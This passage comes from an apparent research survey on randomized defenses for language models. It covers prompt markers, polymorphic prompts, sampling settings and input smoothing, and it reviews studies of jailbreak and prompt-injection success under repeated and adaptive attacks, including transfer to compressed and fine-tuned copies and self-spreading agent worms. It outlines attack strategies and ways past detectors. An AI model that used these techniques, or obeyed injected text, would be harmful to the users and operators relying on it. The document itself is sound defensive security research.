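*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar cycle in image classifiers. One defense applied a random transformation to each picture before classifying it and stopped the best attacks of the time. Later attackers overcame it by applying the same transformations while they designed the attack. Athalye and colleagues (2018) developed a general version of this method, called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for an input that works well on average over many random draws, rather than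 for a single draw. In the notation used here, the attacker maximizes *p*(*x*) directly.

Lucas and colleagues then tested what happens when an attacker resubmits the same picture. Their main example was a classifier that makes many noisy versions of a picture and takes a majority vote. If the classifier is right with probability *c* on each try, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *c*^*N*, so a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time is right on all 100 tries only 37 percent of the time. They compared this classifier with one that reused the same noise for every vote. As the number of tries grew, the randomized classifier became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 noisy versions per vote.

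They also attacked fixed and randomized versions of three defenses with full knowledge of how each worked. For two of the defenses, randomness made almost no difference at the usual settings. The third, which uses an image-generating model to clean up the picture, classified 88 percent of the attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise and 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 percent, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Most of the protection therefore came from the cleaning, but some variation in the noise helped.

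The paper makes a good case against relying on randomness when an attacker can keep trying, but removing the randomness doesn't protect a population of copies either. If every copy uses the same fixed noise, a picture that defeats one copy defeats all the others on the first try.

### How much refusals vary

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen (2025) measured how often sampling changes whether a language model refuses a request. (This is not the Larsen of the 2014 software-diversity survey.) Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak wording, to four small models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another language model labeled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five answers at one temperature did not all get the same label.

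| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

Depending on the model, 72 to 82 percent of requests got the same label for all 20 answers. For these requests, sampling changed the wording of the answer but made little or no difference to its safety. The labels varied most for requests about copyrighted text, where what counts as harm is debatable. None of the self-harm requests was unstable by the study's criterion, but there were only 15 of them.

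Even at temperature zero, some labels changed. The study attributes this partly to small differences in GPU arithmetic and partly to the judge, which sometimes gave similar answers different verdicts.

The judge can cause much more inconsistency than the model under attack. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four jailbreak methods on five models and counted an attack as consistent only if the judge returned ten verdicts of "harmful" in a row. This lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. In the most extreme case, raising the judge's temperature from zero to one cut an attack's measured consistency from 86 to 32 percent.

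Changing the attacked model's temperature had a smaller effect, at most 18 points, and in no consistent direction. This fits the formula, which suggests that a higher temperature helps some attacks and hinders others. The test used few requests, so small differences between settings mean little, but it gives no reason to expect that raising the temperature alone would improve safety.

Many attackers also do not need ten successes in a row. Someone who wants a secret from an agent's files needs to succeed only once.

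### How risk grows with repeated tries

If each try on one request has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with *k*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use jailbreak results for 159 harmful requests to explain why the average over many requests falls more slowly. Some requests have such a small *p* that they need a very large number of tries, and there are enough of them to slow the average to a power law. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group, and the attack eventually succeeded on every request.

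Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to forecast risk. They describe how *p* varies between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests that still hold out is then approximately

*C* × *N*^−α

where *C* and α come from fitting the curve to a smaller test. A low α means that many requests have a very small *p*, so the remaining risk emerges slowly.

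With 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler estimate, which used each request's observed success rate, was off by 12 points because it predicted no risk for any request with no successes in the first 100 tries. If each try has a 0.2 percent chance of success, 100 tries will all fail 82 percent of the time, but at least one of 1,000 tries will succeed 86 percent of the time.

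Feng's group tested three attack methods on two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. After 1,000 tries, the attacks had succeeded on 72 to 100 percent of requests, depending on the method, the model and the judge. In one comparison, the method that was worse on a single try had overtaken the other by the 15th try. A defender who measures only single tries may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

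*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. For every model, successes also kept rising, roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. The organizers removed exact duplicates before counting, so these results measure the effect of trying new attacks as well as new samples, as do the tests by Feng's group, where each try could use different wording.

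### Vulnerable requests are not vulnerable copies

Test results can look like population B even when all the copies are the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) gives results for an automated attacker that made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of several scenarios. The last column below shows how many scenarios we would expect the attacker to break if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

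| Model and setting, without extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected with equal chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

These figures are for the models with extended thinking switched on. The successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, so a user whose tasks resemble the others faces less risk. But every copy of Opus 5 is weak in the same scenarios. If an attack has a 7 percent chance of working in a scenario, it has that chance on every copy that an operator uses for the same task with the same settings.

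A single attempt can understate how vulnerable a model is to prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, an injection against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in a graphical interface worked 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

### A test for differences between copies

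To find out whether copies really differ, a defender has to keep the attack the same and repeat it on each copy:

1. Choose one attack and send exactly the same text to every copy several times, starting a new conversation each time.
2. Record whether each try succeeded, and calculate the success rate *p*ᵢ for each copy and the average *p* over all copies.
3. Divide the variation into the part within copies and the part between them.
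4. Repeat the test with other attacks, because copies may differ in their response to one attack and not to another.

For tries that either succeed or fail, the division in the third step is

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The left side is the total variation. On the right, the average measures how unpredictable each copy is, and the variance measures how much the copies differ. Let ρ be the variance of *p*ᵢ divided by the total variation. Then ρ is 0 in population A, where every copy fails 2 percent of the time, and 1 in population B, where 2 percent of copies always fail.

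A quick version is to try the attack once on every copy and then repeat it only where it succeeded. The second try succeeds with probability *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With 1,000 copies, the first round will succeed on about 20 in either population. The second round will succeed on all 20 again in B, but probably on none or one in A.

The full test needs more tries because the measured rates vary by chance. With ten tries at a true rate of 2 percent, most copies will show no failures and some will show one, so copies with the same true rate will appear to have rates of 0 and 10 percent. A defender can also correct for this by fitting a beta distribution to the copies, as Feng's group did for requests. In a simulation with 159 requests, ten tries per request gave much better estimates than five, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000.

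Differences between copies can matter even when ρ is small. Suppose half the copies never fail and the other half fail on 4 percent of tries. The average failure rate is still 2 percent and ρ is only 0.02, but 100 tries will compromise 49 percent of the population, compared with 87 percent if every copy failed at the average rate. The defender should therefore also count how many copies the attack has compromised after 10, 100 and, if practical, 1,000 tries.

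The result can be unreliable if the judge's verdicts vary. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that verdicts on identical outputs depended on how the harmful behavior was described to the judge. It is safer to have a program check whether the agent took the forbidden action. Where that isn't possible, the judge should run at a temperature of zero with the same instructions every time.

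For copies with the same weights, prompt and settings, ρ should be zero. A clearly higher value suggests an unintended difference, such as an old version of the model on some servers. The test is more useful for copies that the defender has deliberately made different.

### When random answers help

Random sampling can protect some copies of a model from an attacker who gets only one try at each. At temperature zero, identical copies give nearly identical answers to the same prompt, so an attack that works on one will work on almost all of them. If sampling lowers the attack's success rate to 60 percent, it fails on about 40 percent of the copies. The benefit disappears if the attacker can keep trying or can find a wording that works almost every time.

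Randomness is also useful when attackers lose something each time they fail. Suppose a fraudster earns $100 from each success and loses an account worth $5 after each failure. On average, an attack that works 2 percent of the time earns $2 per try but costs $4.90 in lost accounts. The fraudster needs a success rate of about 4.8 percent to break even. Anthropic similarly notes that its own tests give the attacker hundreds of attempts, whereas real attackers risk detection each time they retry.

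Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to make an email assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If the emails had been independent attempts with equal chances of success, the success rate would probably be below 0.05 percent.

However, the attempts were not independent. After about 500 emails, the agent recorded in its memory that the messages were probably part of a security exercise. When it processed several emails together, obvious attacks at the start made it more likely to treat later ones as suspicious, so Irarrázaval began giving each email a fresh context. The volume of emails was easy to notice, but the defender bore most of the expense. Processing them cost more than $500, and Google suspended the assistant's account for three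 days.

Randomness may be most valuable against an attack that spreads by itself. Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers have extended prompt injection to worms that pass from one agent to another. If each infected agent sends the attack to *m* others and each message works with probability *p*, then each infected agent infects *m* × *p* others on average, and the outbreak eventually dies out if that number is below one.

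If each infected agent sends the message to 20 recipients, an attack that always works infects all 20. At a success rate of 2 percent, each infected agent infects an average of 0.4 others, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches fewer than two in total on average. If each infected agent sends the message three times, the chance of infecting a given recipient rises to 5.9 percent and the average to 1.18, so the outbreak can keep growing. In population B, the attack always works on 2 percent of copies and never on the rest, so the average stays at 0.4 even if agents resend the message.

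## Varying the prompt around one language model

The prompt can give each copy of a language model a secret that an attacker has to guess, which sampling does not. An operator can put a random string around a customer's text, reword the instructions or change the sampling settings, separately for each deployment or even each request. This is closer to address randomization than the other ways to vary a language model. The weights stay the same, users notice little, and generating the secret takes almost no computation. As with address randomization, the protection depends on whether an attack needs the detail that the secret hides.

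### Random markers around untrusted text

A model that summarizes an email receives its instructions and the email as one continuous text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, altered the untrusted part so that the model could recognize it, and told the model not to obey anything in it. They tried three versions of this method:

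- *Delimiting* puts a marker before and after the text.
- *Datamarking* puts a marker between all the words.
- *Encoding* rewrites the text in a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The Microsoft group tested these methods on 1,000 documents containing variations of a simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With no defense, the attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo 50 to 60 percent of the time in a summarizing task. Delimiting cut that roughly in half, datamarking to 3.1 percent, and encoding to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding lowered them badly because GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 did much better with encoding.

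Nothing in these documents was written to get around the markers. Hines's group knew that a real attacker might try, and advised against plain delimiting because anyone who learns the marker can fake the end of the untrusted text. They suggested choosing a new random marker for every request. With *k* characters from a set of *N*, there are *N*^*k* possible markers, so five characters from a set of 32 give 25 bits of entropy. They also suggested inserting the markers at random places, since an attack written without spaces would otherwise escape datamarking.

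It isn't clear that keeping the marker secret adds much protection. Hines's group saw little difference between one marker and another. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) inserted a marker into emails every eight characters and found that it helped mainly by breaking up *tokens*, the fragments in which a model reads text. This made the model less likely to recognize the attacker's phrases as instructions. A publicly known marker would break up the same phrases. Similarly, in the 1997 test of stack padding, a fixed shift might have stopped the old attack as well as a random one did.

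### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, built a defense around the secret choice itself. Their Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA) works as follows:

1. For each request, the software picks a pair of markers at random from a list.
2. It puts the user's text between them.
3. It names the pair in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and tells the model to ignore any instructions between the markers.

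To make the list, the developers started with 100 pairs, kept the 20 that best resisted a set of strong attacks, and had a language model produce variations of those. After several rounds they had 84 pairs. Long markers with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" did best, and emoji did worst.

Suppose an attacker knows the whole list of *n* pairs and guesses one. A right guess defeats the defense. A wrong guess may still succeed, with probability *q*, because the model may follow the attacker's text anyway. The attacker's chance is then

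*P* = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *q*

Only the guessing term shrinks as the list grows. With *q* at 5 percent, the upper limit that the developers give for their list's average, the formula gives:

| Pairs of markers | Entropy in bits | Chance that the attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 14.5% |
| 84 | 6.4 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1% |
| 2^96 | 96 | 5.0% |

The first few bits of entropy greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, and additional bits barely lower it further. Going from 84 pairs to 2^96 adds about 90 bits but lowers the chance by only about one percentage point. An attack that works 5 percent of the time succeeds as often as one that has to guess a little over four bits.

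Wang and colleagues tried each of 1,200 attack texts five times on four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9 percent on GPT-4, 4.3 percent on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33 percent of the time. The paper gives no rates for the same attacks without the defense, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from PPA. PPA's extra step took 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 30 to 500 milliseconds for defenses that run a separate detector model.

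Another experiment, on GPT-3.5, used the same list of markers throughout and varied only the wording of the system prompt around them. The best of five wordings let through 21 percent of attacks and the worst 95 percent, though all five had the same amount of randomness. The wording, which PPA does not need to keep secret, made far more difference than a longer list could.

### Ninety-six bits and a 38 percent success rate

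PPA's list is public, and an attacker who gets the model to reveal a marker can reuse it the next time PPA selects it. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore replaced the list with 96-bit markers generated afresh for every request. Liu also worked on the original PPA. They sent fixed attack texts to Llama 3.3 70B and, for one attack, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

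| Attack and model | Success with the list | Success with fresh markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised spelling and urgency, Llama | 88 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Disguised spelling and urgency, DeepSeek | 45 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Claim to override earlier instructions, Llama | 9 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Instruction split into parts, Llama | 26 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

The difference on DeepSeek could easily be chance. The improvement on Llama is large, but the attack still succeeds 38 percent of the time, which is remarkably high against a 96-bit key. An attack that had to guess the marker would never succeed. The researchers used the same text in 100 requests, each with its own marker, which is almost exactly how one would measure reach. The attack's reach is therefore about 0.38, the same as if it had to guess 1.4 bits.

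The improvement on Llama may not come from unpredictability either. The fresh markers all use one long format with the labels "BEGIN" and "END", which the PPA developers had already found to work well, whereas the markers on the list use many formats. To separate the effect of the format from that of unpredictability, the researchers would have needed a third condition with one fixed marker in that format.

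Fresh markers do help against leaks. One attack used a prompt to make the model repeat the markers, and it worked every time with either method. An attacker can use a leaked marker from the list when it comes up again, but a leaked fresh marker is useless for the next request. Generating the markers took 2.7 microseconds. In ratings by Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers also used as the judge, the answers to 100 ordinary requests showed no loss of quality.

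### Changing the settings and the system prompt

Some operators can only reach a model through its vendor's interface, where they control the system prompt and the sampling settings. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024), in *FlexLLM*, tried to use these controls as a moving-target defense against jailbreaks. Besides temperature, they varied the maximum length of the answer and two settings that restrict sampling. *Top-k* limits sampling to the *k* most probable fragments, and *top-p* limits it to the most probable fragments that together reach a probability of *p*.

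Before deployment, the method tries every combination of these settings on a set of harmful requests and gives each combination a weight. There are 3,990 combinations, or nearly 12 bits. It also has ChatGPT reword a system prompt, changing up to ten words at a time, and keeps the versions that resist attacks. For each request it then draws a combination at random according to the weights. (As printed, the algorithm gives *less* weight to settings that led the model to refuse, which is the opposite of what a defense needs. This is probably a slip in the description.)

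The researchers tested five open models of about 7 billion parameters against four kinds of jailbreak. On Dolphin, a model without safety training, the average success rate fell from 33 to 15 percent. On Vicuna it fell from 9 to 3 percent and on Llama 2 from 3 to 1 percent. The other two models resisted every attack without any defense. One attack succeeded 10 percent of the time with no defense and 74 percent of the time against a competing defense, and the paper's headline claim of a reduction "from 74% to 0%" uses the higher figure.

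An additional experiment tested whether the random choice matters. Averaged over all models and attacks, the paper's figures come to:

| Method | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One fixed combination of settings | 16% |
| A random combination for each request | 15% |
| The full method, with weights and chosen prompts | 4% |

Choosing settings and prompts at random was hardly better than not changing them. Both were worse than the 9 percent the paper reports for undefended models, so the baselines may not be comparable. The gain seems to come from finding good settings and prompts. An operator could find the best ones and keep using them, but the researchers did not test that.

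In the paper's test of an adaptive attacker, two jailbreak methods succeeded 0% of the time against the defended Llama 2. This doesn't show that the defense stopped them, because both methods also had a 0% success rate against Llama 2 with no defense in the paper's main results.

### Altering the input and voting

An operator can also vary the attacker's text. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense against jailbreaks in which an automatic search finds a string of odd-looking characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With some kinds of change, altering 10 percent of the characters in these strings reduced the attack's success rate to below 1 percent.

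SmoothLLM makes several copies of the user's text, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then judges whether each answer is harmful, takes a majority vote, and returns one of the answers on the winning side. If each altered copy leads to a safe answer with probability *a*, and there are *N* copies, with *N* odd, the chance of returning a safe answer is

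Σ C(*N*, *t*) *a*^*t* (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*), for *t* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*

The vote makes the more common result even more likely. If 80 percent of altered copies lead to safe answers, a vote among five copies raises the chance of a safe answer from 80 to 94 percent. But if the attack is a persuasive story in ordinary English that still works on 70 percent of altered copies, the same vote lowers the chance of a safe answer from 30 to 16 percent.

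SmoothLLM reduced the success of two attacks based on character strings to nearly zero. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) says that SmoothLLM protects only moderately against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and that this protection doesn't justify the loss of quality. It proposes changing the prompt's words while keeping the meaning. This might remove a cleverly chosen phrase, but a faithful paraphrase would preserve any persuasion that lies in the meaning.

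The method also multiplies the computation needed for every request by the number of copies. It defends against fragile attacks, but the more successful jailbreaks tend to be robust. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models in *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. The most successful attack, which disguises the request as another task, worked 67 percent of the time on average. One that makes random changes to the text until a version succeeds worked 18 percent of the time.

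### What the key hides

Each of these methods has a key, and each key hides something real:

| What varies | What the attacker can't predict | What still works without knowing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markers | The string that ends the untrusted text | Persuading the model to act on text inside the markers |
| Settings and system prompt | The exact wording and the sampling rules | A request that works under most wordings |
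| Characters of the input | Which characters will change | Ordinary language that survives a few typing errors |

Unlike a memory exploit, a prompt injection doesn't depend on getting an exact number right. It succeeds if the model treats the attacker's text as a reason to act, and that tendency comes from the model's weights, which every copy shares. The marker then resembles the do-nothing instructions a compiler can insert before a gadget, which add entropy without hindering the attacker.

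The marker is also in the model's input, so an attack can refer to "the end of the document" without quoting the marker and rely on the model to infer which string is meant. This resembles the deputy attacks that Evans and colleagues described, which changing the key does not stop.

There is good evidence that the weights matter more than the prompt. Xu's group added the same fixed safety reminder to two models. It prevented an average of 91 percent of the jailbreaks that had worked before on Llama 3 8B, but only 31 percent on Mistral 7B. They conclude that such defenses depend heavily on the model's existing safety training.

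Rewording the system prompt does make copies differ from one another, unlike sampling. Whether the differences help depends on how they line up with the attacks. Suppose a defender has two prompts, and the attacker has two attacks with these success rates:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Half the copies on each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Attack 2 | 10% | 60% | 35% |

If every copy uses prompt A, the attacker chooses attack 1 and has a reach of 0.6. Splitting the copies between the two prompts lowers the reach to 0.35, whichever attack the attacker chooses. But if both attacks do better against prompt B, the defender should give every copy prompt A. The PPA developers' five wordings, with attack success rates from 21 to 95 percent, look more like this second case, and choosing among them at random would have been much worse than always using the best one.

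An operator who rewords prompts has to test each version. Memory layouts rarely need such testing, because one random address is about as good as another. In their survey of prompt security, Hong and colleagues found that some defenses lower the quality of ordinary answers, and that a defense can turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

### When the attacker moves second

The evaluations so far mostly used attacks that existed before the defense did. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and companies published a much harder test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection:

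| Type of defense | Defenses tested |
| --- | --- |
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Extra training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON |

In their main automatic attack against agents, a language model proposes several attack texts, the software tries them on the defended system, and another model scores how close each one came to succeeding. The first model then tries to improve the best attempts. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios, in which an agent used tools for messaging, travel or office work. For other defenses, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

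Most of the defenses had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of them. Spotlighting is the closest of the 12 to the methods in this section:

| Model | Standard attack, no defense | Standard attack, spotlighting | Adaptive search, no defense | Adaptive search, spotlighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
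| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

Spotlighting did not slow the attacker on the first three models. On Gemini, the median number of attempts before the first success was 14 with the defense and 13 without it. Nasr and colleagues say the prompt defenses offered no improvement over an undefended model. That is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where the attacker's success rate fell by 28 points, though they expect a larger budget would break it too. With spotlighting, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose slightly on Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, but fell from 73 to 68 percent on MetaSecAlign and from 57 to 39 percent on Llama.

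People did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69 percent, the best single participant in 75 percent, and the participants together in all of them. Participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting. On four of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with spotlighting than without it, but participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, so the markers did not necessarily make attacks easier.

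The study did not test the randomized defenses PPA, FlexLLM or SmoothLLM. It describes spotlighting as special delimiters, the version that Hines's group had advised against, and does not mention choosing them at random, so it may not have tested a fresh marker. I doubt that a fresh marker would have helped much, because a common successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, an argument that works without the marker. The types of attack that worked were also the same with and without the prompt defenses.

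The attacks also worked against defenses that use a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request, which the attacker doesn't know, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway. The search defeated it 76 percent of the time on Llama when given no information about the method, and 95 percent of the time when given full information. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of attack. The attackers didn't need to learn the string to find texts that let the detector repeat it and still changed what the main model did.

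The search behind these percentages wrote a new text for each scenario and counted a success if any of up to 800 attempts worked, so they don't measure how often one finished text would work on other copies. That share might be smaller. The only direct figure for it here is Dorzhiev and Liu's 38 percent, which came from an attack that nobody had tuned against their markers.

### Is it enough to stop attackers who don't adapt?

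Many attackers reuse whatever already works, so a defense that stops copied attacks would be useful even if an expert could beat it. Nasr's group accept this argument for detectors, which they say can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The evidence is better for detectors than for markers. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON cut the standard attack's success from 30 percent to zero, while spotlighting cut it only to 28 percent. However, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74 percent to 58 percent with MELON and 39 percent with PIGuard. In Dorzhiev and Liu's smaller test, Protect AI's detector caught the disguised-spelling attack that fresh markers let through 38 times in 100, and it raised no false alarms on 20 harmless inputs. But in the 2025 study, Nasr's search got past the same company's detector on Llama in a median of only 22 attempts, so that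 protection lasts only until an attacker runs such a search.

These defenses may also add less protection to newer models. The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without spotlighting. If a model already refuses copied attacks, only tuned attacks remain to defend against.

An attacker who faces a million different memory layouts of a compiled program has to adapt the exploit to each one, but an attacker who has found a persuasive text can send it unchanged to every copy of the language model, whatever its marker. Generating a fresh marker takes the defender a few microseconds and is still worthwhile because it removes the attacks that forge the end of the untrusted text, provided the operator doesn't give the agent more authority because of it.

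For agents with real authority, limiting what a successful injection can do is more promising. Nasr's group left out defenses in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because these would have blocked the attack in most of their scenarios. Injected text may still mislead such an agent, but too late to change its actions. They caution that this approach suits only some tasks and makes agents less useful.

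### Testing on keys the attacker has not seen

An operator who wants to know what a secret prompt is worth can test it against adaptive attackers as follows:

1. Publish the scheme, including the format of the markers, the pool of prompts and the range of settings. Keep the keys.
2. Draw two separate sets of keys at random, one for tuning and one for the final test.
3. Let the attackers work against the tuning keys with full feedback. Use people as well as automatic search, and state how many attempts they had.
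4. Have them submit one finished attack text.
5. Send that text once to each key in the final set, in a new conversation each time, and count the successes.
6. Repeat the final test with one fixed key that the attackers know, and let them tune against it. The difference between the two results is what the secrecy is worth.
7. Run ordinary tasks with the same keys to measure the loss of quality.

The separate tuning keys matter because attackers can look for a text that works well on average over many keys, as they did against randomized image classifiers. A test that only replays old attacks will miss this kind of attack.

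If the attack succeeds on none of 300 unseen keys, its reach is probably low but may not be zero. An attack with reach *r* has a (1 − *r*)^300 chance of failing on all 300. That chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 0.01, so the 95 percent upper bound on the reach is about 1 percent.

| Successes on 300 unseen keys | 95% upper bound on reach |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

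A success rate of one percent corresponds to fewer than seven bits. To show by testing that a scheme provides 16 bits, as address randomization did on old 32-bit systems, a tester would have to try an attack against almost 200,000 keys without a single success. Testers of memory randomization can instead count the address bits that an exploit must contain, but nobody knows how to do the same count for a paragraph that persuades a language model.

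The bound also covers only the attack that the testers submitted. If they submit 20 attacks and all of them fail on the same 300 keys, the joint upper bound for all 20 is about 2 percent. A new attack could still succeed on every key. Operators should repeat the test when new attacks appear, using keys that no attacker has used for tuning. If each deployment keeps its key for a long time, they should also try each attack several times per key, since an attack that succeeds only occasionally can fail on a single try.

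## Combining models with different weights

A model's tendency to follow an attacker's instructions comes from its weights, so an operator who wants copies that fail on different attacks can vary the weights. The cheapest way is to compress one model or slightly change its weights, and the most expensive is to combine models that different companies trained. In each case, the operator needs to know how often an attack found on one model also works on another, which researchers call *transfer*.

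### Compressed and disturbed copies

Phones and laptops usually run compressed models. *Quantization* compresses a model by rounding every weight to one of a few allowed values. A 4-bit copy allows sixteen values and is about a quarter of the original's size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and with 34.8 percent after compression. Of the 180 prompts that worked on the original, 126 (70 percent) also worked on the compressed copy and 54 did not. Another 13 worked only on the compressed copy, so 91 percent of the prompts that worked on the copy also worked on the original.

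The compressed Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognizing harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the compressed Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

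Everyone who downloads the same compressed file gets the same rounding errors, so quantization produces only one new variant. An operator could produce many by adding different random noise to each copy's weights, which would be the closest thing to a key inside the model. Kaya tried six random changes on Llama, each as large as the rounding error. Their effects on compliance ranged from a 7.3-point decrease to a 6.5-point increase and averaged close to zero. An operator could keep only the safest of many noisy copies, but then every user would get the same one.

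Noise does change which prompts work. Even with 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts in the test with supplied openings, though the overall rates barely changed. Kaya attributes this to answers that were already close to the line between complying and refusing. An adaptive attacker would probably look for prompts that produce answers well past that line, where a little noise can't change the verdict.

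Compression can also create weaknesses that the original model lacks. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) describes strings of text that had no effect on the full model but jailbroke its compressed copies. A developer who tests only the original will miss these weaknesses.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Most companies that run their own model start from an open one and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on examples of their own task. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well attacks survive fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned eight open chat models separately on each of five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics, then attacked the fine-tuned models with 100 harmful requests. The table shows averages over the five fine-tuned versions of each base model. The first three columns of results come from the same automatic search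 for a string to add to the request.

| Base model | String tuned on the target itself | String tuned on its base model | String tuned on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | Attack designed to transfer, built on the base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 24% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 9% | 0.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 12% | 1.4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44% | 17% | 19% | 89% |
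| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 30% | 3% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 65% | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70% | 40% | 22% | 86% |

A string tuned on the base model works between a third and a little over half as often on a descendant as one tuned on the descendant itself. This protection disappears against the attack in the last column, which Tan's group built using the base model and its other descendants, without trying it on the target. For all eight base models, it succeeded more often than strings tuned directly on the target. Compressing the descendants to 4 bits changed its success rate by at most 5 points, and further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points.

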